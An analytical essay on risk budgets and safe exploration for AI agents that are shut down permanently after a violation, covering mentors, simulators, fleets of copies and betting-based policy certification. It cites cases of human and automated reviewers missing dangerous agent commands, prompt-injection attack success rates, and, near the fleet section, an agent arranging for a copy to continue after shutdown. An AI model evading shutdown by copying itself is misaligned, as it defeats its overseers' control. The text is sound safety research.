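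However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. When it isn't deferring to its mentor, it takes whatever action it thinks best, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could destroy itself by generalising badly. Their guarantee also measures value from the agent's current position, so even an agent in permanent shutdown would match its mentor, since the mentor could do no better from there.

### How an agent can learn when to ask

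Tracking beliefs about every possible environment is impractical outside simple cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do without it in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They score the agent by its chance of surviving every step. The agent never observes its survival chances and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

Relying on a mentor can provably fail badly, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, averaging 1 in 40,000. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It will choose the wrong action about 450,000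 times, so its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000. In general, if the agent asks on a shrinking share of its steps as the run gets longer, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches certainty.

The mentor in this example can follow any pattern of answers across the sections. The problem becomes solvable if the agent knows the mentor's policy belongs to a simpler class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. If the mentor always brakes above some unknown speed and never below it, the class of possible policies has a VC dimension of 1.

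The 2024 paper covered only survival and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 by reducing the problem to an easier one in stages. They begin with a prediction task in which the agent guesses the mentor's action at every step and then learns the right answer. For a simple class of policies, known algorithms make a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, T.

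In the next setting, the agent sees the answer only when it asks, and it asks at random, on average in k of the T steps. Because it learns only from those steps, it can make up to T/k times as many mistakes in total as it would if it saw every answer.

The agent also limits the harm from each mistake. Before following its prediction of the mentor's action, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If there is none within a distance ε, it asks the mentor. This relies on an assumption called local generalisation, meaning that if an agent in one situation uses the mentor's action from another, its chance of survival falls by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, two X-rays with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably indicate a similar risk of cancer. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, each mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance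 of catastrophe, so 30 mistakes add at most 3 percentage points.

The last stage bounds the lost reward. Since the agent never sees its survival chances, the guarantee holds for any definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumption, so ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone can count as a catastrophe. If the total chance of this is δ, the agent loses at most about δT in reward over T steps. As T grows, δ shrinks towards zero, and so does the loss per step.

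The number of questions also grows more slowly than T, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. For situations that take n numbers to describe, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks and its extra chance of catastrophe are both about

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

Over a million steps, this is 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. Halving it takes a run 16 times as long for n = 1 and about 4 million times as long for n = 10. Restoring the logarithm raises the 3% chance of catastrophe to about 44%. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible with very little prior knowledge, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build. Local generalisation may not hold for software, which can fail without warning.

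### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

A mentor's mistakes are as dangerous as the agent's own, because the mentor acts in the agent's environment and a violation during a mentored step also ends the run. Deferring to a mentor is safer only if the mentor already knows what is dangerous. In version A, a mentor who knew that the new method was safe could remove the risk, but one who was only guessing would run the same trial at the same p.

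An agent that only matches its mentor also takes on the mentor's risk. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of a violation per episode, an equally good agent has a 63% chance of being shut down within 1,000 episodes, even though it has no regret relative to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it. Kosoy's agent is even more sensitive to its advisor's mistakes, because it treats any action the advisor might ever take as safe. If the advisor takes a fatal action once in a billion steps, the agent could take that action whenever it expects the action to increase its reward.

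A mentor can also be too cautious to teach the agent anything useful. If the mentor in version A never tries the new method, an agent that copies the mentor will never discover that the new method is better. Kosoy avoids this by requiring the advisor to take the best action occasionally, but an advisor who can do that while avoiding every fatal action already knows most of what the agent is trying to learn.

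In all these models, the mentor responds within the same step. A person may take minutes, which is too long for a delivery robot with a pedestrian in front of it. The agent therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. If the mentor is permanently absent, the agent needs a safe method that it can use indefinitely.

People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but ordinary users approve 97% of the agent's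 requests.

If an agent proposes a fatal action in 0.1% of its episodes, it has a 63% chance of being shut down within 1,000 episodes. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of those actions lowers that chance only to 58%. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught 89% in the same test that produced the 13.6% figure, which would lower the chance to about 10%. The software developer Willison points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

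A mentor can approve an agent's actions or demonstrate good ones. Cohen and colleagues say that if a mentor can reliably recognise dangerous actions, blocking them is better than using Mentee, because it interferes less with the agent. But they suspect that in complex environments, mentors avoid many dangerous actions only because they are unfamiliar, and wouldn't recognise the danger if an agent proposed one. A mentor who demonstrates doesn't need to recognise dangerous actions, but the agent has to ask for help at the right moments. Anthropic's coding agent already pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

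### Practising in a simulator

A violation in a simulator need not shut the agent down permanently. The agent can start again and use what it learned, so it loses very little by exploring there. A designer who needs 300,000 clean test episodes to support a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 can also run them in a simulator, where a failure uses up only computing time.

A simulator can also label dangerous states. Shaik and Venkataraman propose a safety layer that estimates, for each action, the chance that the agent can still get back to where it started. The agent follows its own policy only while this estimate is high enough. The layer learns these estimates with the help of an oracle that identifies states with no way out. Outside a simulation, an agent with one life can't collect examples of such states for itself.

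The estimates are only as accurate as the simulation. For tasks such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, Kosoy rules out simulators that don't reflect "all the intricacies of the physical world". Plaut and colleagues say that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that nobody prepared it for.

Suppose the risk of a violation in each real episode is s + g, where s comes from dangers that the simulator includes and g from dangers it leaves out. Enough simulated episodes without a violation can push the upper limit on s as low as the designer likes, but they give no information about g. If s is 1 in 100,000, the simulator predicts a 1% chance of shutdown over 1,000 real episodes. If g is 1 in 1,000, the true chance is about 64%. Unless the designer can certify a limit on the difference between simulation and reality, the only direct evidence about g comes from real episodes,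 in which the first violation shuts the agent down permanently.

Training can make g worse, because the harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a method that works only because of the simulator's errors. For example, if a simulated floor is never slippery, a robot searching for the fastest route may settle on one across wet tiles.

But a simulator can reduce the risk even if it gives no information about p. Suppose that, in version A, the simulator correctly predicts whether the new method is better than the known one, but not whether the trial will cause a violation. The agent can then skip the trial in the 80% of cases where it would gain nothing. At p = 5%, its ruin probability falls from 5% to 1%, and its expected total reward rises from about 1,045 to 1,085.

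A designer can also let the agent practise in the real world under protection. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to make sure that a child can recover from its mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Ideally, the child learns enough in those years to recognise which unknown dangers to leave alone. A designer could similarly suspend the shutdown rule while an agent practises somewhere it can do no serious harm. The agent would still face the unmeasured risk when it left.

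### Sending a copy first

If an owner runs many copies of an agent, the first violation shuts down only one of them. The others can keep learning and avoid the action that caused the violation.

Suppose 100 copies each take an independent 1% risk of permanent shutdown. On average, one copy shuts down, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A single agent that takes the risk 100 times has the same 63% chance of being shut down, which would leave its owner with no agent. The owner of the copies has a 98% chance of losing no more than three.

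An owner with 100 independent robots receives something close to the average over many copies, so that average is a good guide for the owner, although it was misleading for a single delivery robot, which lives through only one run. In version B, a single agent that maximises expected reward has a 24% chance of finishing with less than the safe total. If 100 independent copies follow the same plan, about 33 of them shut down, but the chance that the whole fleet earns less than its safe total of 100,000 is well under 0.1%. This holds only for a limited period, because a fleet that keeps facing the same risk eventually runs out of copies unless the owner replaces them.

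Copies help even more with one-off risks, because only one of them has to take the risk. Suppose one of 100 copies runs the trial in version A, and a method that proves safe and better for that copy is safe and better for all of them. The expected gain to the fleet is

9,990(1 − p) − 1,000p.

At p = 5%, this raises expected reward by about 9.4%, compared with 4.5% for a single agent, and the owner risks only one copy. The trial is worthwhile for any p below about 91%, ten times the limit for a single agent.

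A copy that cared only about its own reward would refuse the trial at any p above 9.1%. Even at a lower p, it would rather let another copy go first. The designer therefore has to reward every copy for what the whole fleet earns.

An owner can also use copies to gather evidence that a single agent can't. Limiting p to 5% in version A takes 59 clean trials, and 59 copies can run one each. The owner sees the copies that shut down as well as the survivors, so the record includes any violations. If the risk were 5%, about three of the 59 copies would be shut down.

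### When a fleet is no safer than one agent

All of this depends on the copies failing independently. The table shows what happens to 100 copies that each take a 1% risk once, under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Average number of copies lost | Chance of any violation | Chance of losing all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures, and only the violator shuts down | 1 | 63% | practically 0% |
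| A shared flaw, so that all fail together or none do | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Independent failures, and any violation shuts down every copy | 63 | 63% | 63% |

If the copies share a flaw, the average loss is the same as if they failed independently, but the owner loses either all of them or none, as with a single agent. Copies of one model are likely to share flaws because they have the same training. The repeated METR runs that Zhao cites also tended to succeed or fail together.

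An owner can limit the damage by letting one copy go first while the others wait. If a flaw appears immediately, the owner loses one copy instead of 100. This doesn't help if the flaw stays hidden until a later event affects every copy at the same time, or if the violation spreads to the others before anyone can stop them.

If one violation shuts down every copy, for example because a regulator withdraws the owner's licence, a larger fleet is more likely to be shut down. At a 1% risk per copy per episode, 100 copies have less than a 1% chance of all getting through five episodes without a violation. To keep the fleet's chance of shutdown to 1% over 1,000 episodes per copy, each copy's risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 100,000 for a single agent.

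The designer also has to decide what counts as one agent. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere after the original stops receiving observations and rewards. They note that on some theories of personal identity, this agent has not been destroyed. A shutdown rule that stops only one running program would do little to deter an agent that values what its copies do afterwards.

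Copies don't protect anyone else from a violation. If each violation injures a bystander, 100 copies with a 1% risk each injure one person on average, whether or not their failures are independent. The owner can absorb the loss of a copy, but the injured person has no spare copies. If the harm to others is H, measured in the same units as reward, the fleet's trial in version A is worthwhile only if

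9,990(1 − p) > (1,000 + H)p.

If H is 100,000, which equals everything the fleet would earn with the known method, the largest acceptable p falls from 91% to 9%. An owner who doesn't have to pay for the harm would still accept a p of up to 91%.

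## How should a lifetime risk budget be set and spent?

A designer who caps an agent's lifetime probability of ruin at b, say 5%, gives it a risk budget. Every action that might cause a violation uses up part of that budget. Dividing the budget takes only simple arithmetic, but the agent can easily waste it, or overspend it many times over by resetting it after each risk it survives.

### Keeping the accounts

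Before each episode, the agent can record a charge, which is an upper limit on the hazard of what it is about to do. If the charges never add up to more than b, the ruin probability is at most b. This is because the probability that the agent reaches episode k and then commits a violation in it is at most the charge for that episode, and the ruin probability is the sum of these probabilities over all episodes. This is the union bound again, so the episodes need not be independent. The agent can also choose its charges as it goes along, as long as their total cannot exceed b whatever happens.

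The simplest division is an equal one. A 5% budget over 1,000 episodes allows 0.005% per episode. An agent with no fixed lifespan needs charges that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and one common schedule allows the k-th charge to be

6b/(π²k²).

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these charges add up to exactly b. If b is 5%, the first charge is 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the tenth 0.03%. The first ten use 94% of the budget.

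The designer has to decide whether k counts episodes or uses of the new method. If k counts episodes in version B, the allowance covers the method's 0.1% risk only in the first five episodes, which is the worst time to take it. The agent's expected total would be 997.5, less than with the safe method. If k counts uses, the agent can save five uses for its last five episodes, and its expected total is 1,002.5. Most of the budget still goes unused, because the first use is allowed a 3.04% risk and carries only 0.1%. An agent that carries unspent allowance forward can use far more of the budget.

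The known method's own risk uses some of the budget before any exploration begins. If that risk were 1 in 100,000 per episode, 1,000 episodes would use about one percentage point. Each risk estimate deducted from the budget also has to be an upper limit, not a best guess. If the designer is only 99% sure that all of these limits are high enough, the remaining 1% has to come out of the budget too.

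### Spending risk where it buys most

An equal split does have one advantage. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, considers an AI system that works in stages, first classifying network traffic and then identifying the type of attack. If each stage k has an error probability of at most a_k, given that the earlier stages succeeded, all K stages succeed with probability at least

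(1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) … (1 − a_K).

For a fixed total of the a_k, this product is largest when they are all equal, because the logarithm is concave. A hazard is already a probability given survival so far, so the result applies directly to permanent shutdown. But dividing the budget equally helps very little. The ruin probability can reach 5% if one episode takes a whole 5% budget, and 4.88% if 1,000 episodes share it equally. Li adds that every division gives the same guarantee under the union bound alone, and that giving more of the budget to the harder stages might work better in practice.

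Li's result also doesn't account for what the agent gains by taking risks. In the worked case, 0.005% per episode is too little for the new method in version B or for any trial worth considering in version A. An agent that split its budget equally across episodes would therefore never use any of it.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates the alternative with a racing driver who must keep the chance of hitting a wall below 0.1% for the whole race. A good driver keeps well clear of the wall on the straights, where driving close to it gains nothing, and takes the risk at the corner, where doing so shortens the route. The paper's planner does the same by choosing the route and the division of risk together.

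Ono and colleagues also work out how much the union bound overstates the true risk. If the possible violations exclude one another, the bound is exact. If they are independent, a 1% budget corresponds to a true risk of about 0.995%. If all N of them always happen together, the true risk is only 1/N of the budget. Under permanent shutdown, the first violation rules out the rest, so the bound overstates the risk only by counting episodes that the agent is shut down before reaching. An agent with a 5% budget can therefore use the new method in version B 51 times under the exact calculation, compared with 50 under the union bound.

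The agent can compare uses of the budget by calculating how much expected reward each one adds per percentage point of risk. If the trial in version A carries a 2% risk, it raises the expected total from 1,000 to about 1,078, a gain of about 39 units per percentage point. In version B, using the new method in the last episode adds about 5 units per percentage point, and the 51st use from the end adds about 4.5.

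An agent that has both options should therefore run the trial first. With a 5% budget, it can do so in its first episode. If it discovers the better safe method, it doesn't need to take any more risk. If it doesn't, it can spend the remaining 3% on the risky method in its last 30 episodes. Its expected total is about 1,089, with a ruin probability of 4.3%, compared with an expected total of about 1,024 if it spent the whole budget on the risky method.

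Choosing the trial with the highest gain per percentage point of risk can lower the total gain, because an agent can't run part of a trial. Suppose the budget is 5%, one trial gains 90 units for 3%, and two others gain about 70 each for 2.5%. The first gains slightly more per percentage point, but running it leaves too little budget for either of the others, which together gain about 140.

### The re-planning trap

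An agent that replans after every episode may choose each new plan to keep its probability of ruin from then on within 5%. This restores the full risk budget every time the agent survives, even though the rule sounds like the original cap.

In version B, the mistake is harmless for an agent that maximises undiscounted reward, because it saves the risky method for its last 51 episodes and every new plan also has it wait until then. An agent that discounts future reward with γ = 0.99 prefers the extra reward sooner, so it first plans to use the risky method for 51 episodes and then stop. After surviving the first episode, it makes a new plan with a fresh 5% budget, which again allows 51 uses starting immediately. This repeats after each episode, so the agent never stops using the method, and its ruin probability is 63% even though every plan respects the cap.

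The same thing happens with one-off risks. Suppose an agent with a very long life has an endless supply of untried methods like the one in version A, each with a 5% risk. A 5% lifetime budget allows one trial. An agent that renews the budget after each survival will keep trying methods until it finds a better one or is shut down, and its chance of shutdown is 21%. If it used up a new budget in every episode, the lifetime cap would become a 5% limit per episode. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer, which treats its current position as a new home after every step, has this weakness.

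The cap applies to the agent's whole way of behaving, judged from the start, and that includes renewing the budget after surviving a risk. The risks the agent has survived are now known to have done no harm, but this doesn't justify a renewal.

The correct remaining budget follows from one equation. If the agent has b left and takes a risk h, then b must cover h now and the later ruin probability b′ if it survives:

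b = h + (1 − h)b′, so b′ = (b − h)/(1 − h).

An agent that starts with a 5% lifetime risk budget and survives a trial with a 2% risk of violation has 3.06% left. This is slightly more than the 3% that simple subtraction gives, but well below the original 5%. The agent has to store the remaining budget as part of its state, like the remaining allowance in Castellano and colleagues' method.

A fixed penalty for a violation avoids the problem, because the agent weighs each risk the same way whenever it plans. With a penalty of about 446 in version B, an agent that doesn't discount would use the new method only in its last 51 episodes, without having to remember a budget. But the penalty matches the 5% cap only if the designer's figures for risk and reward are right.

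People can make this mistake too. A company that gives the same system a new 5% risk budget every year accepts about a 40% chance of shutdown over ten years.

### Betting that a policy is safe

Each amount deducted from the budget must be an upper limit on a risk that nobody knows exactly, so someone has to test a new policy before the agent relies on it. The Kelly criterion gives the amount to stake on a bet, and betting can also be used to run this test.

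Suppose a policy is acceptable if it causes a violation in less than 5% of trials. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets on every trial that the policy will behave safely. Let m be the 5% limit, λ the size of the bet, and Y the result, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Each trial multiplies the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(m − Y).

The bets are favourable only if the true violation rate is below 5%, in which case a sensible bettor's wealth grows. Otherwise, the bettor's wealth doesn't grow on average, so a large gain is evidence that the policy is safe.

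The strength of the evidence follows from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity starts at 1, never becomes negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Lundberg's bound and the drawdown limit for Kelly gamblers rest on the same reasoning. If α is 5%, the tester certifies the policy once the bettor has $20, and an unsafe policy has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however long the test runs.

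This lets the tester check the result after every trial and stop at any time, which ordinary statistical tests don't allow. If the tester repeated an ordinary 5% test after each trial and stopped at the first pass, a policy exactly at the limit would almost surely pass eventually.

The size of the bet affects how quickly a safe policy passes. With the largest permitted bet, 1/(1 − m), a policy passes after 59 clean trials, the same number as under the ordinary rule for a clean record, but a single violation reduces the bettor's wealth to zero. With a bet half as large, a safe policy needs 116 clean trials, but a violation only halves the bettor's wealth, which takes about 27 more clean trials to make up. The Kelly bet makes wealth grow fastest and so gives roughly the shortest test. With it, a policy with a true violation rate of 1% passes after about 120 trials on average. In practice, a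 tester doesn't know the true rate and has to estimate the best bet from the results so far.

An agent that faces permanent shutdown can't supply the trials itself, so the data must come from somewhere else.

### Certifying policies trained in a simulator

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) describes a method called Dejavu, in which a baseline policy operates in the real environment while a possible replacement trains in a simulator. The replacement doesn't act in the real environment until it has passed a betting test based on the baseline's records.

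The method judges one policy from another's records by reweighting the recorded costs. Suppose the baseline turns left in 20% of its visits to a junction and the candidate would turn left in 30%. Costs that follow a left turn are then multiplied by 1.5. The weights multiply over successive steps, so ten such turns in a row would give a weight of about 58, and a few unusual runs could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore cuts off weights above about 2.7, and its training procedure keeps the candidate's behaviour close to the baseline's.

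A candidate passes when the upper limit on its expected cost is at or below the permitted cost. The baseline keeps collecting data until the candidate passes, looks unlikely to pass or has used up its data allowance. The test is still valid if the simulator is poor, but the candidates it produces will need more data or never pass.

A system that keeps improving needs many such tests, and each could certify an unsafe policy by mistake. An older method, HCPI, allows a 7.5% chance of error in every test, so the combined bound on the chance of any error exceeds 100% after 14 tests. This is the same problem as the re-planning trap. Dejavu instead divides a single allowance α among all its tests. Half of α covers the tests up to the first successful update, a sixth covers those from then until the second, a twelfth covers those until the third, and so on, with the fractions adding up to 1. Each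 share is divided among the candidates tested in that period, including those that fail, and the method fixes how much each candidate gets before it collects any data.

When a candidate passes, its test's error allowance carries over to the next test. If every candidate passes, the allowance per test approaches 65% of α instead of shrinking to zero. Carrying the allowance over is valid whether or not the candidate was safe. If it was safe, certifying it was not a mistake and used none of the allowance. If it was unsafe, the failure whose probability α limits, at least one mistaken certification, has already happened, so later mistakes don't add to that probability. An agent can't renew its risk budget this way after surviving a trial, because it did run the risk of shutdown.

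Splitting an error allowance across updates also limits the agent much less than splitting a risk budget does. The data a test needs grows roughly with the logarithm of 1/α. With a total α of 7.5% and none of it passed on between tests, the tenth update would get 0.07% and the first 3.75%, but the tenth update's test would need only about 2.2 times as much data. By contrast, an agent with one fiftieth of the risk budget can take only about one fiftieth of the risk.

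Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most α plus the probability that the first baseline was already unsafe. In their experiments, α was 7.5% and the baseline's probability of being unsafe was 2.5%, so the bound was 10%. They tested three simulated tasks: a robot running under a speed limit, a robot moving to a goal past hazards, and a walk across a grid with icy tiles. They made the training simulator deliberately too optimistic and used a second simulation with different settings as the real environment. They ran each method 20 times per task.

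| Method | How it updates the policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dejavu | Trains in the simulator and tests before deployment | Within its error allowance on every task, with the most reward of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Trains in varied simulations with a penalty where they disagree, then deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward, after the researchers tuned the penalty for each task |
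| HCPI | Proposes and tests candidates using real data | Safe, but hardly improved |
| CPO | Learns directly in the real environment | Most reward, but often deployed policies above the cost limit |

The proof assumes that cutting off large weights never changes anything, which requires candidates to keep 100% of their weight. In the experiments, they kept on average 80% in the running task, 92% in the hazard task and 98% on the ice. Cutting off weights can only make a candidate look safer than it is. The guarantee therefore didn't strictly apply in these runs, though the policies' measured costs support the method.

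The method also certifies something much weaker than a limit on ruin. In the running task, each step above the speed limit counted as 1, the discount factor was 0.99 and the discounted total could be at most 5. A policy that broke the speed limit in 5% of its steps would just meet this standard, with about 50 violations in 1,000 steps. If the first violation led to permanent shutdown, a correctly certified policy could be shut down almost at once. The word "lifetime" in the paper's title refers to the chance of ever issuing a wrong certificate.

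A designer could redefine the cost, without discounting, as 1 if a violation happens while a policy is in use and 0 otherwise. If the agent used K certified policies in turn, each with a risk of at most r during its period of use, the ruin probability would be at most α + Kr. Dividing α among the tests limits only the first term, the chance of a wrong certificate. A 5% lifetime budget might allow 1% for wrong certificates and 0.4% for each of ten policies. But each data point would have to cover a policy's whole period of use, and a single agent could not collect many of those.

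Dejavu could not certify the trial in version A either, because an agent that has only used the known method has no records of the new one to reweight. If the baseline sometimes tried the new method at random, it would produce those records, but it would already have taken the risk.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses a similar betting test for language models that keep learning after deployment. In its example, a hospital's contract allows at most 5% of the answers that its assistant releases to fail an automatic check. The system releases an answer only if the model is confident enough, and it lowers that threshold when the bettor's wealth shows that this is safe. It divides its error allowance among successive periods using the 6b/(π²k²) schedule. The check covers every proposed answer, so the system can learn from answers it never releases. An agent under a shutdown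 rule could use this idea if a reliable check could inspect its actions in advance. But the method only limits the failure rate, and an agent that failed independently on 5% of its answers would still have a 51% chance of being shut down within 14 answers if the first failure triggered shutdown.

### Budgets for tail risk

A risk budget can also apply to the steps of one task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent a single budget for a whole workflow, such as a series of tool calls. Before each step, the system samples several possible outputs and scores the harm each might do, using fixed rules and a second model. If a weighted average of the worst scores exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and looks for another. After about three failed attempts, it gives a safe standard reply and stops.

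Pan and colleagues tested the system on six language models that newer ones have since overtaken. When attackers hid malicious instructions in the user's request, attacks on four of these models succeeded 45% of the time on average, compared with 77% without a defence. The defended agents did about as well on ordinary tasks as undefended ones. Removing the shared budget did more damage than removing any other part, raising the attack success rate to 86%. This supports keeping one budget for the whole task instead of judging each step separately.

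However, the budget restarts with every task, so it doesn't limit the agent's lifetime risk of ruin. It is also measured in harm scores, not probabilities. Looking at the worst outcomes is useful when harm varies in degree, but it adds little when a violation either happens or doesn't. If a violation has a harm score of 1 and probability q, the plain average of the worst 5% of outcomes is q/0.05, or 1 if q is 5% or more. This average would rank risks below 5% in the same order as q and treat a 5% risk the same as a 50% one. A handful of sampled outputs would also usually miss a risk of 1 in 1,000.

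### The criteria on the worked case

The table applies each criterion to both versions of the worked case, assuming the trial in version A carries a 2% risk. In each episode of version B, the agent under a per-episode cap picks the permitted method with the highest reward.

| Criterion | Version A: choice | Expected total | Ruin | Version B: choice | Expected total | Ruin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
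| 0.1% cap per episode | No trial | 1,000 | 0% | New method in all episodes | 948 | 63% |
| 5% lifetime cap, split equally | No trial | 1,000 | 0% | Known method only | 1,000 | 0% |
| 5% lifetime cap, spent where it buys most | Trial at once | 1,078 | 2% | New method in last 51 | 1,024 | 5.0% |
| Expected reward, no cap | Trial at once | 1,078 | 2% | New method in last 405 | 1,094 | 33% |
| Kelly, with shutdown as zero wealth | No trial | 1,000 | 0% | Known method only | 1,000 | 0% |
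| Kelly, with banked reward as wealth | Trial after about 278 safe episodes | 1,056 | 2% | New method in about the last 320 | 1,091 | 27% |

The per-episode cap leads to the wrong choice in both versions. It forbids a 2% risk that the agent would take once, for a gain of 78 units, and permits a 0.1% risk that the agent takes a thousand times, for a loss of 52 units and a 63% chance of ruin. An agent that planned over its whole lifetime under the same cap would use the new method only in its last 405 episodes, just as it would without the cap.

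A lifetime cap can also rule out a trial that would raise the expected total. If the trial's risk were 6% instead of 2%, running it would still raise the expected total to about 1,034, but it would exceed a 5% cap.

Neither version of the Kelly criterion solves the problem. If shutdown counts as zero wealth, the agent refuses even a good trial. If banked reward counts as wealth, the agent waits 278 episodes before running a trial, even though the trial is just as dangerous then as it was at the start.

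### Who sets the cap, and for whom?

Raising the cap from 1% to 5% adds about 19 units of expected reward in version B. In version A, the same change allows the trial and adds 78 units. Whether either gain justifies the extra risk depends on what a violation does and whom it affects, so these calculations alone can't determine the right cap.

*CENTRY* defines AI risk as expected harm, based on how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect and how fast it could spread. Its monitoring system cannot supply the measure of harm or the acceptable limit, so people have to specify both for each field of use. Ono and colleagues leave the limits to the user. In one of their examples, passengers in a small automated aircraft accept a 1% chance of missing part of their planned route, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Separate limits prevent the agent from treating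 a minor failure and a disaster as the same event. But people on the ground, who could also be hurt, have no say in the passengers' choice.

An owner who doesn't pay for harm to others has a reason to set the cap high, so the people at risk, or a regulator acting for them, need some control over the cap. Even with a low cap, the agent ignores harm to others as long as it stays within the cap, so the designer should also subtract that harm from the agent's reward.

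Suppose each violation does 1,000 units of harm to other people. In version B, the new method is never worth using once the harm per violation exceeds 498.5 units, yet an agent limited only by a 5% cap would use it 51 times. In version A, the 2% trial is still worthwhile because it adds 78 units of reward and causes 20 units of expected harm, and it would remain so until the harm per violation reached about 3,900 units. An agent that counts the harm would therefore run the trial in version A and avoid the new method in version B. The cap still offers some protection if the designer has underestimated the harm.

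It also matters whether the cap applies to each agent or to everything an operator runs. Twenty agents with independent risks of 5% each have a 64% chance of at least one violation between them. If the people at risk will accept only 5% in total, an equal division leaves each agent with about 0.25%, which is too little for the trial in version A. The operator can instead let one agent run the trial, at a risk of 2%, while the other nineteen wait for the result.
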